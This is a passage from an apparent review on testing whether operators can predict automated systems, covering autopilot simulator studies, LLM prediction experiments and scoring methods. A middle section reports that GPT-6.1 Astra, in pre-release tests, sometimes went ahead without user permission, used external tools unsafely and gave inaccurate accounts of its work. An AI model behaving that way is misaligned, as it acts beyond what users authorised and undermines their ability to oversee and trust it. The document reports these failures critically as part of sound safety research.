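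The claim that people can predict an algorithm *only* if it meets the three criteria also depends on how little the participants knew. They had a few minutes with each feed and were not told the rule. A person told to count commas could presumably do it. The theory allows for this because training can make a concept available, but that makes a low score after brief exposure poor evidence about trained operators. The experiment shows convincingly that people can predict some very complex algorithms, but it does not show that the three criteria are the only ones that matter.

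### Generalising from one answer to another

Someone using a chatbot more often needs to predict whether its answer will be right than its exact wording, which they seldom need to predict. They can judge whether it will be right by how good the model seems to be at similar questions. This concept of the model's ability is available and compact, and it is aligned if the model makes mistakes where people expect them.

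Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this kind of judgement. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests and ranged from law to logic puzzles.

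For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that people would doubt a model on a hard question if that model had failed an easy one, but that success on an easy question would do little to raise their expectations.

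Language models did not always fit these patterns. Meta's Llama 2 calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked which positions the players held in a soccer match, then got a nearly identical problem wrong.

This kind of mismatch can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. Users of the second may conclude that it can do any mathematics and give it single-variable calculus too. A larger share of the answers they receive are then wrong, even though the second model can do everything the first can.

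To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's expectations against the models' answers. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *b* be the probability that a person gives to a right answer. The score for one question is:

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 99 describes someone who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers then scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. These are the results for three of the eight models:

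| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable model, had the best score of the eight at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. However, the differences in the last column are small. Because of the scaling, the score at 99% depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the questions a model gets wrong, and getting fewer wrong barely improves it. The result suggests people would be slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's mistakes than of Alpaca's, but it does not show that relying on GPT-4 would have led to more mistakes overall.

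The method used in this comparison is more useful now than the ranking. The expectations came from the small language model trained on the survey, and participants did not know which model they were judging. The models are also far behind those of 2026, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change with experience.

More recent work asks people to predict the answer itself. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question, a model's answer, and a variation on the question. For example, the question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the variation whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted the model's answer to the variation, even if they thought that answer would be wrong. They did this first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with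 it, and the explanation made their predictions more accurate. Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. On average, explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by only about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them. The gain also depended on how the researchers had varied the question. The explanations that people read came from GPT-4, so the benefit may differ with newer models.

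### When the agent predicts its own success

An agent might be able to tell users which tasks it will get right, even if they cannot predict this themselves. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, and used these ratings to measure what they call "predictability". This differs from how well an operator can predict the agent, but good confidence ratings would help the operator decide which results to check.

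An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those reports which results are wrong. To show which results are likely to be wrong, the agent has to report higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed, which researchers call discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination also improved on the customer service tasks, but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The agents gave these ratings only after finishing each task, which would be too late to prevent a harmful action.

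### Published statements of intended behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. In Norman's terms, they are part of the system image, along with the chat window, the help pages and the model's statements to users about itself.

If a pilot's guide is wrong about an autopilot, an engineer can correct it by consulting the software. A statement of a trained model's intended behaviour describes the aim of training, and the model may fall short of that aim in ways its developers have not discovered. Someone who has learned the statement perfectly can therefore still make wrong predictions, so the evaluator should not use the statement as the reference model. It is more useful as a source of test cases. For each commitment in the statement, the evaluator can write situations where the commitment applies,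 note what a careful reader would expect, and run each situation several times in different wordings.

Rabanser and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with their customer service tasks. The agents had to verify customers' identities, charge and refund the correct amounts, make no unauthorised changes, and resist attempts to get around the airline's policies. A language model then checked the transcripts for violations. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. The model checking the transcripts could make mistakes. Four rules for an imaginary airline are also a narrow test, so good results on them are little evidence that a model follows a long document covering every kind of conversation.

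Giving a system an explicit limit does not guarantee that operators will predict its behavior correctly. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued after being told what was out of scope, in simulations that the UK's AI Security Institute ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

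On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the reason was the model's behaviour in internal tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or used external tools when this could be unsafe. It also did not always tell the user accurately what it had done.

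The same model was better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says OpenAI wants an agent to push through obstacles but stay within the limits the user has set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this balance remains difficult to find.

The case shows how an update could make a user's mental model wrong. OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, which people already used. Someone who had learned when the earlier model would stop and ask might have expected the new one to do the same. If the agent had then described its work inaccurately, they would have had little chance to correct this belief. Because OpenAI found the problem before release, there is no evidence of how users would have responded.

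Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, like the other two accounts, relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report. None of the three indicates how often the model or its predecessor exceeded its limits, so the size of the change is unclear. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

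## Measuring whether operators' models match the system

OpenAI's internal tests showed what GPT-6.1 Astra did, but only a test of users could have shown whether they would expect it. An evaluator can run such a test with a reference model, which can be a list of rules or a sample of behaviour. The evaluator decides which behaviours matter, picks cases, chooses a method, scores the answers and interprets the scores.

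Testing starts with the rare, dangerous transitions that the evaluator identified while building the reference model, and with any other behaviour where a wrong prediction could do serious harm. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, its operators have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An evaluator can look for uncommanded actions and weak feedback in the reference model and the displays, then test whether operators' models have gaps in the same places.

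Woods and Sarter also report that crews seldom discover their mistake from the displays. They usually notice it when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have been wrong for some time, so asking operators for a prediction before the system acts is better than counting surprises.

### Choosing the cases

A test needs ordinary cases, rare cases, and pairs of cases on either side of a boundary, where a small difference changes what the system does. For example, Javaux predicted that pilots would forget two conditions in the Boeing 737's rule for levelling off after a go-around: that the target altitude is more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft at the start, and that the stabiliser is in a suitable position. Under the simplified rule, which omits both conditions, the aircraft levels off in all four of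 these invented cases, each with the autopilot on two channels.

| Case | Go-around begins at | Target altitude | What the aircraft does | Simplified rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 feet | 3,000 feet | Levels off | Levels off |
| Just inside the boundary | 900 feet | 2,000 feet | Levels off | Levels off |
| Just outside the boundary | 1,100 feet | 2,000 feet | Climbs through the target | Levels off |
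| Rare: stabiliser out of position | 500 feet | 3,000 feet | Climbs through the target | Levels off |

A pilot who relies on the simplified rule gets two of the four right. If the evaluator instead drew 100 go-arounds at random from airline service, and the forgotten conditions mattered in only one, the same pilot would score 99%. That score is a fair estimate of how often the pilot will be right at work, but it hides the gap that could cause an accident.

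The evaluator can report both by scoring each kind of case separately and weighting the scores by how often each kind occurs. If an operator is right in 95% of ordinary cases and 40% of rare ones, and rare cases make up 2% of use, the operator will be right about 94% of the time overall, but the 40% is the more worrying figure.

Nobody knows in advance where a trained system's boundaries are, so the evaluator has to search the sample of its behaviour for pairs of similar inputs that produce different results. For example, a language model may solve only one of two nearly identical problems.

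### What each method can show

Evaluators can ask operators to predict what the system will do, explain something that has already happened, describe the system, or rate how well they understand it. They can also watch operators work.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | Whether operators know what the system will do in many different cases | Whether they would notice such a case at work, and why they gave the right answer |
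| Explaining a past surprise | Which rules and causes operators can recall | Whether they would have expected the event |
| Simulator scenario with planted events | Whether operators notice a problem and respond in time | Behaviour in the many cases that do not fit into one session |
| Interview or drawing | False beliefs that the evaluator had not thought of | Whether operators use those beliefs when they make a prediction |
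| Self-rating | How confident operators are | Gaps that operators do not know they have |

Sanchez and colleagues point out that these methods assume different things about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare. A drawing task assumes that people can draw their model, while a prediction test assumes only that the model affects their answers. If one study finds that most users of a chatbot have a poor model of it and another finds that most have a good one, the difference in methods may explain the disagreement.

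*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that researchers studying computer systems typically use structured interviews, or ask people what they are thinking while they do some other task. In another method, called teach-back, the user explains the system as if teaching it to someone else. These accounts may not reflect the model people actually use, and *How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) treats the validity of such surveys as a key question for human-centred AI research. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by interviewing people before writing the prediction test, then turning each false belief that comes up into a case where that belief leads to the wrong answer.

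### Asking pilots to explain a surprise

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots short written accounts of a properly working autopilot doing something unexpected and asked them to list as many possible causes as they could. Of the 202 pilots who completed the questionnaire, 178 gave answers clear and complete enough to analyse. Every pilot received a scenario about take-off. The researchers divided the other four scenarios between two versions of the questionnaire and distributed these at random, so 89 pilots answered each of those four.

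The researchers coded an explanation as "complete" if it described how the conditions in the scenario could have made the autopilot behave that way. They coded it as "correct" if it gave an accurate cause but did not say how that cause led to the behaviour. Both counted as acceptable. An answer did not count if it offered a fix without an explanation, ignored the conditions in the scenario or made no sense to the coders. They coded an answer as "wrong" if the pilot gave an implausible cause, admitted not knowing or left the question blank.

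| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable | Pilots with no acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, after a sharp turn towards it | It met the beam too steeply, too fast or too close in to turn within its bank limit | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The autopilot had begun to capture the earlier altitude and was no longer responding to new selections | 49.4% | 41.6% |
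| Did not turn when commanded just after take-off | The autopilot does not allow turns until the aircraft reaches a certain altitude | 48.3% | 32.0% |
| Did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route, so the computer held the last heading | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| Missed an altitude restriction during a programmed descent | Whether the aircraft could meet it depended on its position, height, speed and energy, which the computer combines out of sight | 21.3% | 60.7% |

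The remaining pilots gave both acceptable and unacceptable explanations. The paper's abstract reports that success ranged from 19% to 86%, but those numbers appear to be counts of pilots.

Pilots scored highest on the radio beam scenario, which poses the same difficulty in manual flight. The altitude and take-off scenarios required them to remember a rule that has no equivalent in manual flight. They scored lowest on the two scenarios that depended on how the flight management computer stores and processes data, most of which pilots cannot see. A runway change can also work on one flight and fail on the next, because the gap does not appear if the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share.

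With 89 pilots per scenario, the fall from 83.1% to 21.3% is too large to be due to chance. But the scenarios differ in how much their descriptions reveal, as well as in hidden computation. The description of the radio beam scenario includes a sharp turn, which nearly gives the answer away, while the description of the descent gives only the facts that the pilot programmed it properly and the aircraft missed the restriction. An evaluator could separate the two effects by writing each scenario with and without the decisive clue.

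Flight experience did not predict how well pilots did, although the captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418. Where pilots had learned about automation did not matter either. Those with more experience of automated aircraft did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mauro and colleagues conclude that current training does not reliably give pilots a deep understanding. This seems right, but pilots were told in the questionnaire that a scenario might not apply to the aircraft they were flying, so thousands of hours on one type may not help with a question about another.

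The pilots also knew how each story ended. Someone who can work out afterwards why an aircraft missed a restriction might still have expected the aircraft to meet it.

### Planting events in a simulator

Sarter and Woods watched 20 airline pilots each fly a Boeing 737-300 training simulator for an hour, on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco (*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, 1993). Fourteen had flown this kind of computerised cockpit in airline service, for an average of 1,011 hours, and the other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer sat behind them with a sheet, prepared in advance, that listed the ways the flight might unfold and what the pilot might do.

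A realistic flight might have passed without testing anything of interest, so Sarter and Woods planned the events around known problems. They had already surveyed pilots and observed training courses to find out what caused trouble, and a flight instructor helped them turn each problem into something that would happen on the flight. For example:

- The controller told the pilot to fly outward along a line from a radio beacon. The flight computer only flies towards points, so a pilot who wanted to use it first had to create a fictitious one farther out.
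- The instructor set a marker on the engine display to a value different from the computer's, and the researchers asked which value the automatic throttle would follow.
- During a climb, the instructor pulled back on the control column, which changed the mode. The pilot then had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude.
- The radio beam for the descent to the runway failed at about 3,000 feet.

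They had no time to stage some events, so they asked the pilot about these during quiet parts of the flight, without stopping the simulation. The pilot therefore had to answer while flying.

Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine work such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, including these four:

| Task | Result for the 20 pilots |
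|---|---|
| Say how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 said at once that they would disconnect it |
| Predict the mode displays during take-off | 5 named both important displays, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Say when go-around mode becomes available on the way down | 5 knew the altitude, and 8 more knew only that it depended on altitude |
| Leave approach mode once the aircraft is on both radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

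The answers about take-off show how much a question's wording can affect the result. Sixteen pilots described pulling the throttles back, reversing thrust and braking, but left out disconnecting the automatic throttle, which at that speed would push the levers forward again. When the researchers asked about this step, three realised they had forgotten it. Those three had what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, meaning that they knew the rule but did not think of it when they needed it. A questionnaire that mentioned the automatic throttle would have recorded only that they knew the rule.

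One of the four pilots who answered correctly thought that disconnecting was just standard procedure. This pilot did not know what would happen otherwise, and so could not have used the answer to predict the system's behavior.

The simulator also tested whether pilots noticed a failure. When the descent beam failed, the symbols that depended on it disappeared from the display the pilots were watching. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although Sarter and Woods did not time them precisely. A written question cannot test this because it has to tell pilots that the beam has failed.

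Experienced pilots did much better than trainees on three tasks. For example, all 14 experienced pilots could program an intermediate descent to avoid other traffic, but only one of the six trainees could. Mauro and colleagues found no major difference on the other tasks, so experience may fill particular gaps without producing the general improvement they looked for.

Collecting this much detail meant using a small sample. If 4 of 20 pilots know a rule, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar pilots who know it is about 8% to 42%. These 20 were also volunteers, recruited with the help of one airline.

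*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports a later study of Airbus A320 pilots in a simulator that reproduces a complete flight. Pilots of this more advanced aircraft still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation. There also appeared to be more situations in which they could intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the automation acted more independently and its parts were more closely linked.

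A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the display, or may have looked and not understood it. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, describes a Boeing 747-400 simulator study that he and his colleagues designed to distinguish the two. They recorded where 20 airline pilots looked during a one-hour flight and tested their mental models afterwards. At three points in the flight, the researchers artificially changed a mode display to see whether the pilot would notice. If a pilot looks straight at a wrong mode, carries on, and later answers test questions about that mode incorrectly, the likely cause is a gap in knowledge. If the pilot never looks, knowing more about the mode may not help unless that includes knowing when to check it.

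### Asking operators how well they understand

Self-ratings take the least effort to collect, but evaluators can easily give them too much weight. In Mauro and colleagues' survey, only eight pilots said they knew a "small" or "very small" amount about automation. Yet more than half of the pilots who answered about the runway change or the programmed descent gave no acceptable explanation.

Sarter and Woods found more problems in the simulator, and more serious ones, than they had expected from pilots' answers in earlier surveys. The surveys covered different pilots, so this is only an indirect sign of overconfidence. But some participants were surprised by what they didn't know, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

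The ratings have some value. Mauro and colleagues found that pilots who considered the flight management computer more predictable also explained its behaviour somewhat better. Confidence ratings are more useful when collected with each prediction by the evaluator, who can then identify the wrong answers that the operator was sure of. These are more dangerous than wrong guesses, because an operator who is guessing has a reason to check.

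### Letting users accept or reject an AI's work

An AI system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on error boundaries that Bansal and colleagues published in 2019. Participants decided whether an object was defective, and could accept or override an AI system's recommendation. They earned money for correct decisions and paid a steep penalty for mistakes, so people who learned where the AI failed could earn more by overriding it there.

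*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) notes that Bansal and colleagues used participants' performance to gauge how accurate their mental models were. This measures what people do rather than what they say. But performance also depends on how well participants can do the task themselves and how much they fear the penalty, so two people with the same model of the AI could earn different amounts.

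In 2023, Kelly and colleagues used a more direct measure, which Han and colleagues also describe. Kelly's team asked participants to predict how accurate an AI would be on rounds of 12 trivia questions and rewarded close estimates. A participant may correctly predict that the AI will get nine questions right without knowing which nine answers to trust.

Han and colleagues wanted a test for translation, where an output can be partly wrong and still good enough. They played participants short passages of French speech and showed them a machine's English translation of each sentence. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine's version or request a professional translation. A separate AI model then had to answer a multiple-choice question from the English text, so that participants could not rely on their own general knowledge.

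A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence the participant had retranslated. In a four-sentence passage, retranslating one sentence left 9 points and retranslating all four left none. A participant who didn't retranslate the sentence containing the damaging error lost 6 points. The researchers calculated "regret", the difference between the highest possible reward and the one the participant received. If one sentence in four needed retranslation, a participant who requested two, including the right one, received 6 of a possible 9 points, a regret of 3.

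The test had 16 questions. In 11 of them a translation error led the AI model to a wrong answer, and in the other five the translation was good enough. Assuming four sentences in every passage and one damaging sentence in each faulty passage, simple strategies would have given these results:

| Strategy | Questions answered correctly | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every translation | 31% | −6 |
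| Retranslate everything | 100% | 0 |
| Retranslate only the damaging sentences | 100% | 159 |
| Average of the 45 participants | 68% | 45 |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of the mental model here, because a user who retranslates everything gets every answer right without knowing anything about the machine. The same problem appeared in the experiment, where 15 participants saw likely errors highlighted, 15 saw a transcript of the French, and 15 had no help. The highlighting group had the most correct answers (70%, against 65% without help) but the lowest average score (39, against 47), because they often retranslated whatever the software had marked. The transcript group had 68% correct and an average score of 50.

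Participants generally improved with practice, except those with only basic French, whose regret rose as they requested more retranslations to avoid the penalty. Participants most easily learned to spot incomplete or unnatural English, and mistakes caused by noisy or similar-sounding speech. They found it hardest to learn that the machine did worse on sport than on science. Presumably they would often have missed a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

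Han and colleagues report that their main differences were statistically significant, but when they divided participants by both French ability and type of help, each group had only four to seven people. Participants may also have improved over the 16 questions because they learned the scoring system. And because the researchers deliberately chose so many faulty passages, participants could score better by learning that errors were common in the test. In everyday use, where errors may be rarer, expecting errors that often would waste time.

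### Scoring predictions

Suppose an operator answers 30 questions with two possible answers each, and gets 24 right. The score is 80%, but a different 30 questions might have produced another result. The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of that uncertainty. If *p* is the share of right answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

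For 24 out of 30, this gives about 63% to 90%. The operator is very probably doing better than guessing, but may have a mediocre model or an excellent one. With 80 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Giving the same 30 questions to 20 operators would provide 600 answers, but this helps less than it seems to, because the answers still cover only 30 situations and people tend to miss the same ones.

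The score also has to be read against the ceiling that a variable system imposes. Suppose each answer is the usual one in half the cases, and the system gives the usual answer for a case on 90% of runs. The ceiling is then 90%, and guessing scores 50%. An operator with 80% has therefore achieved three-quarters of the attainable gain over guessing:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

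The uncertainty grows in the same proportion. The interval of 63% to 90% becomes roughly 32% to 100% of the attainable gain, so 30 questions are too few to judge one person with confidence.

The evaluator has to estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy from repeated runs, and a few runs will make it look too high. If a system chooses between two answers at random, the more common answer in five runs will make up 69% of them on average, although nobody can expect to predict more than 50% of its answers correctly. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of runs to find the usual answer and a fresh set to measure how often it recurs.

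Users can also score high when most cases have the same outcome. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at 27 of 30 tasks. A user who always predicts success is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the three failures. Another user predicts six failures, including two of the three real ones. This user is right on only 25 tasks, or 83%, but knows something about where the agent fails.

Scoring successes and failures separately, then averaging the two scores, corrects the ranking. The first user is right about 100% of the successes and 0% of the failures, an average of 50%, which is no better than guessing. The second is right about 85% of the successes and 67% of the failures, an average of 76%. The 67% is unreliable because it rests on only three failures, so the evaluator should add more cases in which the agent fails, as Han and colleagues did with faulty translations.

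An operator with a false model can still answer a balanced set of cases correctly. In Kempton's comparison of thermostat theories, the false valve theory led to the right answer on three questions out of four. An evaluator who asked only those three would give full marks to someone who held that theory. Before the test, the evaluator should write down the false models that operators are most likely to hold, work out what each one predicts, and include enough cases where those predictions differ from the reference model's. The evaluator should score these cases separately, because a high total may come entirely from the others.

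### From a score to a cause

The acceptable score depends on the consequences of a mistake, so the evaluator should set the standard for each behaviour before seeing any results. A score of 80% might be good enough for predicting which posts a social media feed will show, but not for predicting whether an aircraft will level off.

Comparing results from different methods can help find the cause of a low score. If operators answer correctly on paper but miss the same event in a simulator, they probably know the rule but either do not notice that it applies or lack the time to use it. If they can explain an event afterwards but could not predict it, they may need a prompt they would not have at work. If they fail even with a written description and no time limit, the evaluator can give them the rule and test them again to see whether they did not know it or it is too complicated to apply.

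Testing operators can change their mental models. Three pilots remembered the automatic throttle only when the researchers mentioned it, so they might have answered correctly on a second attempt. A retest therefore needs new cases that involve the same rules. Chatbot users also need a new test after an update, scored against how the new version behaves.

### What regulators require

US rules for certifying large aeroplanes already require the equipment that flight crews use to be "predictable and unambiguous" in any behaviour relevant to operating the aircraft (Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 25.1302). The design must also let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The applicant has to show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely do everything it is meant for. The section does not specify how often pilots must predict the equipment's behaviour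 correctly.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 14 requires these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

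An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not prescribe a test either. Its wording concerns what the system enables overseers to do, so a provider might argue that clear instructions about the system's limits are enough. A prediction test on the people who will oversee the system, with cases on both sides of those limits, would be much better evidence that they understand them. Most pilots in Sarter and Woods's study could not say how to abandon a take-off at low speed, even though they had completed or nearly completed a full training course.

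## Choosing between displays, explanations, training and redesign

When operators fail a prediction test, the evaluator has to choose a remedy that fits the cause. Operators who couldn't see the information they needed should get a better display, and those who never learned a rule should get training or an explanation. If trained operators still cannot apply the rule in time, the system should be redesigned.

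Cost and delay may lead an airline to retrain its pilots even when the display or the design is at fault. Vakil and Hansman point out that airlines can change training and procedures quickly and fairly cheaply. New displays cost more, and a better way of designing the automation would probably have to wait for the next aircraft.

### Displays

The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 had a fault that a better display could fix, because its control panel made a 3.3-degree path look almost the same as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. On the later panel, the two readings differ in length, so pilots are much less likely to confuse them, but the change only helps if they look at the panel. Vakil and Hansman report no test of the new panel. They describe it as a retrofit and say that such changes tend to happen only in extreme situations because they are so expensive.

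A clearer panel shows only what the autopilot is doing now. Vakil and Hansman also built a display that shows what it will do next, using a side view of the flight that works like the moving map pilots already had for horizontal navigation. A green line shows the path the aircraft will follow if nobody changes the settings. A circle on the line marks each coming mode change, green if the change is programmed and yellow if the automation will make it by itself. In one example, the aircraft is descending along its programmed path. About three nautical miles ahead, the green line bends away from that path at a yellow circle, because the computer predicts that the aircraft will be going too fast there and the automation will change mode.

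Eight airline pilots tested the display by watching a researcher fly a simulator. They pressed a button and spoke up when the automation changed mode without a command, when someone had entered something incorrectly, or when they saw anything unsafe. They also did an unrelated task, because just watching the screens would have been unrealistically easy. After each scenario, they explained why the event had happened, and the researchers checked whether they had understood its underlying cause.

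Pilots understood the events better with the display, but the difference was significant only at the 90% level. The display helped most when it could show an event before it happened. In one scenario, the aircraft was not going to reach a required altitude by a waypoint. Pilots with the display warned air traffic control sooner and could say how far past the waypoint the aircraft would reach that altitude.

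Pilots rated the display as useful for many tasks, including some where the measured benefit was small because another instrument already showed the same information. They were volunteers and may have liked new technology. They also saw little value in the part that showed whether the elevator or the throttle was controlling the flight path, although this is what distinguishes two of the MD-11's descent modes. An evaluator should therefore judge a new display by whether it improves predictions, and consider pilots' ratings separately.

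A display can show only the upcoming changes that the automation can predict. Vakil and Hansman acknowledge that nobody can accurately predict well in advance when an aircraft will enter a protection mode, because this depends on the weather and on what the pilots do next. If the green line is sometimes wrong, pilots also have to learn when to trust it.

The designer can also make a display more prominent when the autopilot enters a mode that pilots rarely see. This would partly make up for their lack of practice with that mode, but only after it engages.

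### Explanations of AI systems

A mode display is of little use for an AI model that estimates prices or answers questions. Designers often try to explain how such a model reaches its answers.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a very complete explanation, the model's whole formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model, a weighted sum that added, for example, $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the model's estimate. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features of an apartment or all eight, but chose the apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded estimate for all but one apartment.

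In the first experiment, participants with a model studied ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's price estimate, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its estimates best. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, and on average seeing the weights made their predictions worse. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth. The pattern fits the theory that people can predict an algorithm only if they can hold its rule in mind as a single idea.

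Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a large mistake. One of the new apartments, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overvalued it because it counted bathrooms without comparing them with bedrooms. In both experiments, participants who could see the weights corrected this estimate less than those who could not. Someone who predicts a model's output well can therefore still miss its errors, so an evaluator has to test both skills.

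The other two experiments suggest why this happened. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who were then shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, seeing the weights did essentially no harm to participants who also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra detail probably distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Their participants were members of the public who used the model briefly, so trained users might cope better with eight weights.

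Explanations did improve predictions in Hong and Roth's experiment, but those explanations were short accounts of a single answer. Length may partly explain the difference in results, although the tasks and models also differed.

A language model has billions of weights, so showing them all would be useless. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tried summarising the model's internal activity instead. They asked 80 people to write a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for an emotional support chatbot. About half then saw a chart of the traits their prompt was likely to produce, such as empathy or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

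To make the chart, the researchers first had the model answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and averaged them for each set of answers. Subtracting one average from the other gives a list of numbers, *b*, that represents the trait. If *a* is the model's activations at the end of a user's prompt, the score for the trait is:

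*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

The score is high when the activations point strongly in the direction of the trait. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare them across traits.

Before seeing any chart, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. But on all 15 traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have prompts that scored higher for it, so they had some idea of what their prompts would do. Karny and colleagues add that converting the predictions to the scale of the scores may have made the errors look larger.

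The scores are also predictions, which makes the 11 errors hard to interpret. The researchers checked the scores by having another AI model write prompts with different levels of each trait, then seeing whether the scores rose with the level. The scores tracked the level well for empathy but poorly for hallucination (the tendency to make things up), where the level explained only 34% of the variation. The researchers did not compare participants' predictions with what the chatbots said, so a participant who disagreed with the chart may sometimes have been right.

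The study did not test whether the chart made people's predictions more accurate, because they predicted the traits only before seeing it. People who saw the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour than the others did. They revised their prompts about as often and ended up with similar chatbots. However, they reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards, an average of 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13. That difference was only just significant and was one of ten such comparisons, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it is concerning, because the chart would have raised trust without evidence that users predicted the chatbot any better.

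One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot was not prioritizing them, and then received false information from it. This single anecdote shows how such a chart could be useful. To test whether such charts usually help, an evaluator would ask people for predictions again after they have seen the chart and score both sets against the chatbot's conversations.

### Training and procedures

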